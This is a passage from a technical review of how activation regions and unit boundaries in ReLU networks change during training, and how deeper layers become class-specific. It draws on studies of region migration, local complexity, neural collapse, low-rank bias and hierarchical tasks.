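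Before training, in networks with two layers of 64 units, an average path between the classes already had 71 switches, while one within the malignant class had only 46. Labels can't have caused this difference. The formula for random networks predicts 71 and 47 from the end points alone. Training widened the gap. The number of switches rose by 19% between the classes and fell by 24% within the malignant class and 22.5% within the benign class. On the control paths, it fell by only 4%. For the paths between real samples, the direction of the change was the same in all 50 networks.

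The next table shows the average change in each layer for networks with three layers of 64 units.

| Path | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within malignant | −7.7% | −27.1% | −48.5% |
| Within benign | −7.6% | −26.1% | −45.1% |
| Between the classes | +7.6% | +10.1% | +30.5% |
| Random points (control) | 0.0% | −10.4% | −17.7% |

In the third layer, almost half of the switches within a class disappeared. The ratio of switches between the classes to switches within the malignant class grew by a factor of about 1.2 in the first layer, 1.5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. Some of the drop within classes came from a general decrease in boundaries, since the random paths also lost 18% of their third-layer switches. But a general decrease can't explain why the number of switches between the classes rose.

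These results support the claim about deeper layers much better than region counts do, but counting switches is not the same as comparing layer patterns. The switch count always equals the number of units that differ between the two samples in the first layer, but not always in later layers, where units can switch back along the path. A fall in third-layer switches could therefore mean that the samples' patterns have become more alike, or only that units switch back and forth less often between the samples.

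The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. Özkan and Hirsch tested networks with three layers of 128 units on a single division of the data. In these networks, switches between the classes increased by only 6%, while switches along the random paths fell by 15%. When they raised the variance of the initial biases from 0.1 to 1 in the two-layer networks, training removed only 4–11% of the switches within classes but added 34–41% between them. In every variant, paths between the classes gained switches relative to the control, and paths within a class lost them. All of these results come from one dataset with two classes, so repeating the test on ten divisions of it does not show whether the effect holds for other data.

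Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, found a similar contrast in a much larger network, the convolutional image classifier InceptionV1. They counted the units from a chosen layer to the output that differed between two images, and divided by the distance between the images' representations at the chosen layer. They divided by distance because images of different classes are further apart, which alone would put more boundaries between them. In the trained network, boundaries were less dense between images of the same class than between images of different classes, but in an untrained network they were not. The difference was small, but it grew towards the output. Black and colleagues suggest that two pictures of dogs may share few of the lines and curves that early layers detect, but both contain fur and a dog's face.

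They also expected the predicted class to change mainly where boundaries are dense. They tested this by multiplying a hidden layer's outputs for one image by larger and larger numbers, and found that the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries. As with the boots and bags, the predicted class can change without many units switching.

### Boundaries gather where the predicted class changes

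A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its prediction changes, whereas a unit's boundary is the set at which that single unit switches. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) gave an early sign that training moves unit boundaries away from the data. Novak and colleagues moved the input of a trained MNIST network around ellipses that passed through three images of the same digit, three images of different digits, or random points. Units switched less often near the training images than elsewhere.

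Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, followed this movement during training. Around each sample, they chose 25 random perpendicular directions and took a small step forwards and backwards along each, giving 50 nearby points. Their measure of "local complexity" is the number of units that are active at some of these points and inactive at others, since the boundary of any such unit must pass through the neighbourhood.

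In a ReLU network of depth 4 and width 200, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, local complexity fell at first, rose while the network was fitting its training data, and began to fall again after about 10,000 steps. Around the same time, the network began to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a wrong prediction. Humayun and colleagues computed the exact regions on a plane through three training images and found that the region boundaries had gathered along the decision boundary, a movement they call region migration. The region boundaries had not simply moved from the data into empty space, because local complexity also fell around random points.

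In a network of the same shape whose initial weights were eight times the usual size, two small areas at the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions late in training, while two areas of the same size away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. In a network of depth 6, units in the deeper layers contributed most to this concentration of regions at the boundary. These layers also had large areas in which none of their units switched, so all inputs in such an area have the same layer pattern.

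Humayun and colleagues explain that the deeper layers play this role because their boundaries can bend. A flat first-layer boundary can't follow a curved decision boundary, and it also has to pass through other areas. Depth helps here by placing boundaries where the task needs them, which is a different advantage from making more of them.

The late start of migration is still unexplained. In the breast cancer networks, the separation by class developed much sooner. Özkan and Hirsch used all the training data in every step, so their 300 epochs were only 300 steps. More than half of the change had taken place by step 20, and they saw no early phase in which switches within a class increased. The two results are hard to compare because the tasks differ, and because one measure covers a tiny neighbourhood while the other covers a whole path between samples.

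Batch normalisation is a more serious limitation, since many image classifiers use it. With it, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 had higher local complexity and much less migration, and an 18-layer ResNet trained on the full ImageNet dataset showed no migration. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation centring each unit's values, which places the unit's boundary as close as possible to the training data. This fits Davel and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation raised layer perplexity. Yet Alain and Bengio found with probes that the classes became easier and easier to separate with depth in ResNet-50, whose standard design includes batch normalisation. Region migration therefore does not seem necessary for a network to sort its inputs by class.

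If boundaries gather between the classes, the classes should be recoverable from the arrangement of regions. Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues tested this in *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (2025), using two small networks that had learned to separate two rings and two interlocking half-moons in the plane. They drew a graph with one node per region and a link between regions whose activation patterns differ in a single unit. They used a standard method to divide the graph into two parts with few links between them.

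The division put 19% of the regions that contained training points on the wrong side for the rings and 10% for the half-moons. Giving more weight to regions with more training points put all of these regions on the right side. The weights use the positions of the training points but not their labels, so in these two cases the regions were enough to identify the classes when combined with the location of the data, but not on their own. But both datasets consist of clearly separate shapes, which makes the task easier than it would be for images.

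### What a low density of boundaries implies

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, give a theoretical account of these observations, using a different definition of local complexity. They add a little random noise to the biases of a trained network and ask how much boundary lies near an input x on average, relative to the volume of the neighbourhood. In the plane, that is the length of boundary per unit of area. Averaged over the data, this density is the network's local complexity. If s(x) is a unit's weighted sum without its bias, local complexity is approximately

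Σ average of ‖∇s(x)‖ · ρ(−s(x))

where the sum runs over all hidden units, ∇s is the gradient of s with respect to the input, and ρ is the probability density of the unit's noisy bias. A unit counts at x only if a path of active units connects it to the output. The formula closely resembles the one that Hanin and Rolnick used to count switches along a line, but here the weights are those of a particular network, and the average covers the inputs that occur in the data.

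A unit adds little to the sum if its z is far from zero on the data or if it hardly reacts to small changes in the input. The second possibility leads to a connection with what the layers represent. Patel and Montúfar define the local rank of a layer as the number of independent directions in which its weighted sums can change when the input moves slightly, averaged over the data. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the local ranks of the layers, then

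local complexity ≤ d · C_bias · C_grad · (√r₁ + √r₂ + …)

where C_grad is the largest gradient of any unit and C_bias depends only on the amount of noise. If a layer's local rank falls from 100 to 25, its term is halved. A second bound works in the opposite direction: low local complexity limits the number of directions to which the layers can respond strongly.

A layer with low local rank is insensitive to most small changes to its input, so it is abstract in a local sense. The theorem doesn't imply that the layer gives similar outputs for two quite different pictures of a shoe. It also doesn't involve labels, and a network with constant output would satisfy it.

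The connection with robustness depends on how steep the network's output is on average over the data, which Patel and Montúfar call total variation. For a network with one input, they prove that a low total variation can rule out adversarial examples. Suppose the sign of the output decides the class, and the output at some sample is larger than γ. For the prediction to change within a distance ε of that sample, the output has to fall by more than γ. If the data density is at least c everywhere within that distance, the fall alone adds more than cγ to the total variation. So if the total variation is cγ or less, the prediction stays the same everywhere within distance ε of the sample.

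They then prove, for any number of inputs, that low local complexity limits total variation, apart from correction terms that are often small. This bound is weaker when later layers can amplify a change more strongly, so it may not explain everything that happens during training. In an MNIST experiment similar to the one by Humayun and colleagues, local complexity and total variation both dropped late in training as robustness rose. In other settings, the two changed in more complicated ways.

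Local complexity and local rank moved together most clearly in a network that learned to map one set of random vectors to another. Both dropped suddenly late in training, although the task has no classes. On other datasets, local rank behaved less simply. Fewer boundaries near the data can therefore be a sign of a simpler function in general, and one has to look at where the remaining boundaries lie to connect them with classes.

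### Large activations that keep units from switching

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes that region migration is caused by massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow far larger than all others. They are best known from language models, but the paper also finds them in image classifiers and in small fully connected networks with shortcuts around their layers.

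The distance from a layer's input h to the boundary of one of its units is

|w·h + b| / ‖w‖

A unit with weights (0.5, −2) and no bias has a pre-activation z of 48 on the input (100, 1), which lies about 23 from the unit's boundary. If we set the large value to zero, z becomes −2 and the distance shrinks to about 1. A single large value can therefore keep an input far from the boundaries of many units, provided that their weights for that value aren't too small. Shortcut connections carry the large value to later layers, where it has the same effect.

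Fahradyan and colleagues tested the idea by setting the largest activations to zero in trained networks. The table shows local complexity, measured as Humayun and colleagues do, for a small vision transformer and two language models.

| Network | Unchanged | Largest set to zero | Same number of random ones set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | 47.6 | 62.0 | 47.2 |
| Small GPT | 11.7 | 43.1 | 11.6 |
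| Pythia 160M | 2,483 | 3,256 | 2,518 |

In a fully connected MNIST network with shortcuts, removing the largest activation before the last layer increased the number of regions on a plane from 3,083 to 4,558, and the boundaries returned to the area around the data. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the activation changed. But removing it also damaged the networks in other ways, such as lowering the small GPT's accuracy from 63% to 26%.

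Massive activations can't be the whole explanation, because they mostly don't spread through a network without shortcuts, and Humayun and colleagues observed migration in ordinary fully connected networks, which have no shortcuts. It is also unclear why training produces massive activations.

Massive activations also complicate the connection with classes. Fahradyan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that these activations in language models typically don't depend on the input. If the same large value is present for every input, it keeps a unit either active or inactive for all samples, regardless of class. Such a unit has no boundary near the data and would lower both local complexity and layer perplexity, yet it contains no information about the class. A shortage of boundaries near the data can therefore reflect either class-specific units or units that never switch.

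### Region counts without labels

Networks can also learn from images without labels, so researchers can ask whether the number of regions depends on learning classes. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared seven training methods and counted the regions on a plane through three images of different classes. For each dataset, they used the same encoder architecture with all seven methods. SupCon and the triplet method use labels to draw images of the same class together and push other images away. SimCLR and MoCo draw altered copies of a single image together and push other images away. SimSiam and BYOL only draw the copies together.

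| Method | Uses labels | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet | yes | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SupCon | yes | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| SimCLR | no | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | no | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | no | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
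| BYOL | no | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that methods without labels need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy. SimCLR on MNIST fits this conclusion best, with a third of the classifier's regions and an accuracy 4.5 percentage points lower. But MoCo had more regions than the triplet method on the same images and was 19 points less accurate. All seven accuracies are low for MNIST, where Hanin and Rolnick's small networks reached 95–98%, so these encoders may not be typical.

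With SupCon, the number of regions on MNIST more than doubled in the first ten epochs, whereas with SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL it declined at first. Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that drawing two images together makes them more likely to share activation patterns, which merges regions, and that pushing images apart creates new ones. Their counts fit this explanation only loosely, because BYOL, which never pushes images apart, ended with more than twice as many regions as SimCLR on Fashion-MNIST.

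Methods that only draw images together can fail through collapse, in which the encoder gives every image nearly the same representation. SimSiam normally prevents this with a component called a prediction head. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed it, only about 5% of the initial regions were left after 150 steps. The usual warning sign, a shrinking spread of the representations, appeared only around step 400. A collapsed encoder is extremely abstract because it ignores almost all differences between images, including those between classes.

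## How training produces class-specific layers

A capacity theorem describes what a network can compute with some choice of weights, not which weights training will find. The same kind of network can develop class-specific layers when trained as a classifier but not when trained as an autoencoder. Explaining this difference requires examining how gradient descent changes the weights, the training objective, and the structure of the task.

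### Which samples change a unit's weights

Davel and colleagues looked for the origin of their all-or-none units in the gradient. Take the weight w from unit k in one layer to unit j in the next. For a batch of samples, gradient descent changes it by

Δw = η Σₛ aₛ Σₚ (product of the weights along p) · (target − output)

Here η is the learning rate and aₛ is the output of unit k for sample s. The first sum covers only the samples for which both units are active. The second covers the active paths from unit j to the output layer, meaning those on which every unit is active for s. The last factor is the remaining error at the output where the path ends.

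Suppose η is 0.1 and unit k outputs 2 for a picture of a shoe. One active path, whose weights multiply to 0.5, leads from unit j to the "shoe" output, which is 0.2 when it should be 1. The picture then adds 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08 to w. A picture adds nothing if the network already scores it correctly on every output or if unit j is inactive for it. Training therefore adjusts a unit's incoming weights only to samples that already activate the unit, and mostly to those the network still gets wrong.

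This rule doesn't require the samples that activate a unit to share a label. Davel and colleagues don't derive the all-or-none behaviour from it, but a rough calculation for the last hidden layer suggests how it could arise. Let v be the weight from unit j to the output for class c. While the network's outputs are still near zero, a sample of class c has an error of about 1 at that output and about 0 at the others. If v is positive, the sample's contribution to the weight update raises the unit's z for that sample, and for other samples to the extent that their outputs in the previous layer overlap with its own. If v is negative, the contribution lowers z until the sample no longer activates the unit and drops out of the sum. So if samples of the same class overlap more with each other than with the rest, they tend to end up on the same side of the unit's boundary and then overlap even more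 in the next layer.

The rule is the ordinary gradient written out path by path. It holds in every layer of every ReLU network, including networks too narrow or shallow to develop class-specific layers, so it can't determine the depth at which such layers begin. Reinforcement from layer to layer would also suggest a gradual change, so it doesn't explain the sharp transition.

### Neural collapse

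A second explanation starts from neural collapse, a set of four changes that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. They occur when training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. In the last hidden layer, the outputs for all samples of a class converge to a single point, the class mean. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre and, measured from that centre, to the largest equal angles possible. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For K classes, the cosine of the angle is −1/(K − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. The output weights line up with the class means, and the network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

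If all samples of a class produce identical outputs in a ReLU layer, they activate the same units, so layer perplexity is 1. Perplexity is also 1 if the outputs differ but the samples still activate the same units.

Collapse also reaches earlier layers. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured it in a six-layer fully connected network and two convolutional networks, on five image datasets. The variation within classes fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept growing through the whole network. On MNIST, choosing the nearest class mean already matched the network's own predictions before the last layers, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this happened only at the end. CIFAR-100 was also an exception in that training did not clearly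 reduce the variation within its classes. These measurements use training images, so they don't show how far new images collapse.

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a more regular pattern. They measured the scatter of samples around their class means relative to the scatter of the class means themselves:

D = Tr(S_within · S_between⁺)

where the S's are the two covariance matrices, ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse and Tr the sum of the diagonal entries. After l layers of a trained network, D was close to ρˡ times its value for the raw images, for some constant ρ below 1. Each layer thus reduced D by the same percentage. On Fashion-MNIST, in networks of 4 to 20 layers, the correlation between the logarithm of D and the layer number was −0.997 or stronger. In one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers.

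### A steady process with a sharp drop

He and Su found equal progress in every layer, while the perplexity Davel measured stayed near its maximum and then dropped. These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a layer has 100 independent units and, within one class, each unit's z follows a bell curve whose mean lies r standard deviations from zero. The table shows what this simple model implies for 1,000 samples.

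| r | Samples on the unusual side of a unit | Layer perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2.3% | about 480 |
| 3 | 0.13% | about 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.003% | about 1.0 |

If r² grows as fast as D falls in the 20-layer network, r needs seven layers to rise from 1 to 2 and only four more to reach 3. Perplexity would therefore stay high for many layers and then drop sharply within four, even though every layer contributes equally. Davel's plot of single units also shows a sharp change, which this model doesn't fully explain, because in the model the share of samples on the unusual side declines more gradually.

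It is harder to explain why He and Su find constant progress across layers while Parker and colleagues find a plateau, since their measures differ only in a division by the number of classes. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) suggests a possible reason. It compares the layers to a chain of blocks joined by springs, and finds that strongly nonlinear networks trained with little noise separate the classes mostly in their deep layers, whereas more noise shifts the separation towards the shallow ones. On this account, equal progress is one of several possible outcomes, depending on how the network is trained.

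Classes can separate progressively across layers even in a network with a single linear region, or in one trained without labels. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves, under certain conditions on the trained weights, that a similar measure falls at least geometrically across the layers of a linear network, which has only one linear region at any depth. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports that images of the same digit moved closer together over tens of layers in deep belief networks trained on MNIST without labels. Part of the separation must therefore come from the structure of the images.

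### When collapse is the best solution

Most theory of neural collapse uses the unconstrained features model. This model assumes that the earlier layers can place each training sample at any position, and it optimises these positions together with the weights of the remaining layers. The objective usually also penalises the squared size of the positions and weights.

Collapse is the best solution when only an output layer follows the free positions. *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023) extended this result to several ReLU layers, but only for two classes. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved that full collapse is not optimal when the model covers three hidden layers and at least ten classes, or four or more hidden layers and at least six classes.

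The penalty causes this. If L matrices multiply to give a matrix X, the smallest possible penalty on them is proportional to

s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …

where the s's are the factors by which X stretches its independent directions. For L = 8, a direction with s = 16 costs only twice as much as one with s = 1. With many layers, the number of directions (the rank) matters far more than their strength, so the objective favours describing the classes with few directions.

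For ten classes, the better solution uses five dimensions. It can be drawn as five points with a line between every pair, which gives ten lines, one for each class. Every unit in the intermediate layers belongs to one of the points and is active for the four classes whose lines meet there. Under full collapse, the class means in this model are at right angles to each other. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, each unit can then be active for only one class. Units are perfectly class-specific in both solutions, but they divide the classes differently.

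Súkeník and colleagues proved that samples within a class still converge in the last hidden layer of every optimal solution, and that they approximately converge in all layers of the model if the ReLU is slightly smoothed. They also trained a 20-layer ResNet with five fully connected layers on top, using ordinary but strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The samples of each class converged in all five added layers. In the third of these, the class means occupied 8 or 9 independent directions on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST, whereas full collapse requires 10. In the MNIST experiment, gradient descent found the solution with points and lines.

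Full collapse is still common in practice. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) explains why for linear layers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If the penalty is weak, small changes to a collapsed solution don't lead to the better, low-rank one, so gradient descent can stop there. The set of collapsed solutions also grows faster with layer width than the set of low-rank ones, so wide networks are more likely to collapse.

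Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found the same preference for few directions in deep linear networks even without the penalty. A matrix of fixed total size stretches each direction more when it acts on fewer of them, and this advantage multiplies from layer to layer. With ten classes and four weight matrices after the free positions, a solution with two directions produces outputs about 20 times as large as full collapse does. In the limit of many layers, under some symmetry conditions, the best arrangement places the classes evenly around a circle. Ten classes are then only 36° from their neighbours, compared with 96° under full collapse. More depth can therefore make a network more confident while making its class means harder to tell apart by angle.

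Shortcuts reverse the conclusion for the last layer. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best solutions for these networks are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to full collapse as depth increases. The proof covers training of the whole network, so it doesn't have to assume free positions. In the simplest case, each of L blocks has to move a sample only about 1/L of the way. The squared weights of all the blocks then add up to about L × 1/L² = 1/L, so the weight penalty for moving the samples approaches zero as the network gets deeper. The problem then reduces to the model with a single output layer, where collapse is optimal.

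The theory has an obvious gap as an explanation of class-specific layers. The unconstrained features model assumes that earlier layers already put samples wherever they should go, which is the difficult part of classification. It can explain why late layers keep a class together, but not how the first layers sort the samples or at what depth the sorting is complete. The result for ResNets and transformers avoids this assumption but describes only the last layer.

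### Tasks that come in levels

In hierarchical models, the structure of the task explains the earlier layers. In the random hierarchy model, which Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues introduced in 2023, replacement rules generate the data. Each class can be replaced by any of m short sequences of high-level features, each of those features by any of m sequences of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. The m alternatives are synonyms, so the choice between them doesn't affect the class.

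With ten classes, three levels, sequences of length two and m = 4, each input involves seven choices among four synonyms, so the task has 10 × 4⁷ = 163,840 possible inputs. Deep convolutional networks need on the order of 10 × 4³ = 640 training samples. They succeed by becoming insensitive, level by level, to the exchange of synonyms. This is abstraction in the sense of treating different inputs alike, and training produces it because the ignored differences are irrelevant to the label. But the data were designed to have this structure, and photographs may have it only in part.

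Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved a related result about learning. Their inputs are lists of 1s and −1s. For eight inputs, one of their targets is a weighted sum of three parts:

- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

For d inputs there are 2ᵈ possible products, too many to test individually. The deep network instead learns one layer at a time. It first finds the pairs that occur in the target, then tests only products of features it has already found. The number of layers grows with log₂ d, while the network size, the number of samples and the training time are polynomial in d. A unit that computes x₁x₂ gives the same output for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the rest of the target does not depend on which of the two occurred.

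For the lower bound, Ren and colleagues show that a polynomial whose degree is a power of log d can closely approximate any network of fixed depth and polynomial width with smooth units and weights that are not too large. At least a third of the target's squared size lies in products of √d or more inputs, which such a polynomial can't reproduce. The shallower network's root-mean-square error is therefore at least 1/4 for large d.

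The proof does not cover ReLU units, because they have a kink at zero, and the result also depends on the limit on the weights. A product of 1s and −1s depends only on the sum of its factors, so a single hidden layer can compute it as a zigzag function of that sum. If large weights are allowed, 24 ReLU units in one layer compute the example above exactly, and d·log₂ d units are enough in general. By contrast, narrow one-layer networks cannot approximate the function of Eldan and Shamir, whatever their weights.

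The result is still more relevant to learned abstraction than an approximation theorem, because a training procedure provably finds the intermediate features, building each from simpler ones. But the procedure trains the layers one after another, whereas ordinary gradient descent adjusts them all at once. It also requires the target to contain simple products that lead to the complicated ones. If the target were only the product of all eight inputs, the first layer would have no pairs to find.

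### Abstraction as a shared direction

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses a different definition of abstraction, from neuroscience. For example, a network's inputs might be squares and circles that are either red or blue. In a given layer, the mean output for red squares minus the mean output for red circles gives one difference vector, and the same subtraction for the blue shapes gives another. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If α is 1, changing the shape moves the layer's mean output in the same direction for both colours, so a linear probe trained to distinguish the shapes on red examples also tends to work on blue ones.

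For a linear network with one hidden layer, they solved the course of α during training exactly. Let ν be the strength of the part of the data that depends on the combination of shape and colour, relative to the part that depends on shape alone. With νₓ for the inputs and ν_y for the targets, α ends at

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

If the targets specify shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α reaches 1. If they treat the four combinations as unrelated classes, ν_y is 1. With νₓ = 0.25, the inputs have a score of 0.6, and training on the four classes lowers the score to 0.33.

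Full neural collapse would lower it to zero, because when four class means are equally far apart, the difference between any two is perpendicular to the difference between the other two. A layer can therefore be perfectly class-specific and not abstract at all in this sense. The phrase "more abstract and class-specific" combines two properties that can conflict, depending on what the labels distinguish.

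Yang and colleagues also found that abstraction improves with depth in linear networks. In ReLU networks, α depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, and it is lower after the ReLU than before it. They observed the same drop in two large models, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. The exact solutions require two concepts with two values each, symmetric data, and output weights that are always optimal. But in a convolutional network trained on pictures of simple objects, the score rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

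Older work in statistical physics uses "specialise" to describe how hidden units within one layer take on different roles. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, analysed a network with one hidden layer that learns to imitate another network of the same shape. With few training samples, all its units do roughly the same job. Above a critical number of samples, each unit begins to match a particular unit of the other network. This change is continuous for ReLUs but abrupt for more than three sigmoid units, where the unspecialised state can persist and delay learning. The task has no classes and the network has no deeper layers, so neither result predicts class-specific units. The abrupt change also occurs as the amount of data increases, whereas Davel's occurs with depth.

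### Where the explanations make different predictions

Training on random labels would best distinguish the explanations. The unconstrained features model does not depend on what the inputs look like, so it predicts that late layers also collapse on random labels if the network can fit them. A hierarchical explanation predicts no gradual loss of irrelevant detail, because random labels make no group of details irrelevant. The update rule allows all-or-none units, but these should take longer to form because samples with the same random label have no initial overlap to reinforce.

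Given the low-rank results, stronger weight decay and narrower layers should reduce the number of independent directions, and late units should then respond to several classes each instead of one. The update rule alone gives no reason to expect this shift, which a plot like Davel's could test.

Under the hierarchical explanation, the depth of the transition should depend on how many levels the task has. He and Su found that the best depth was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. This fits the explanation, but it also fits any theory in which harder tasks take more layers. A better test would be to exchange synonyms at one level of an artificial task and record the first layer whose output stays the same. If each layer removes one level, the first unchanged layer should be deeper when the exchanged synonyms are higher in the hierarchy.

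The explanations also differ in timing. Neural collapse occurs late in training, after the training errors have disappeared, whereas the update rule operates from the first step. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) tracked activation patterns on fixed validation samples in fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. The patterns settled about three times earlier than the weights, so much of late training adjusts the linear functions within regions while the samples keep their patterns. If the same holds for Davel's networks, their class-specific patterns formed well before full collapse could have set in, and collapse would refine them later. But Pérez-Corral and colleagues trained their fully connected networks for at most 30 epochs, which may be too short to include late changes like the region migration that Humayun and colleagues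 saw after about 10,000 steps.
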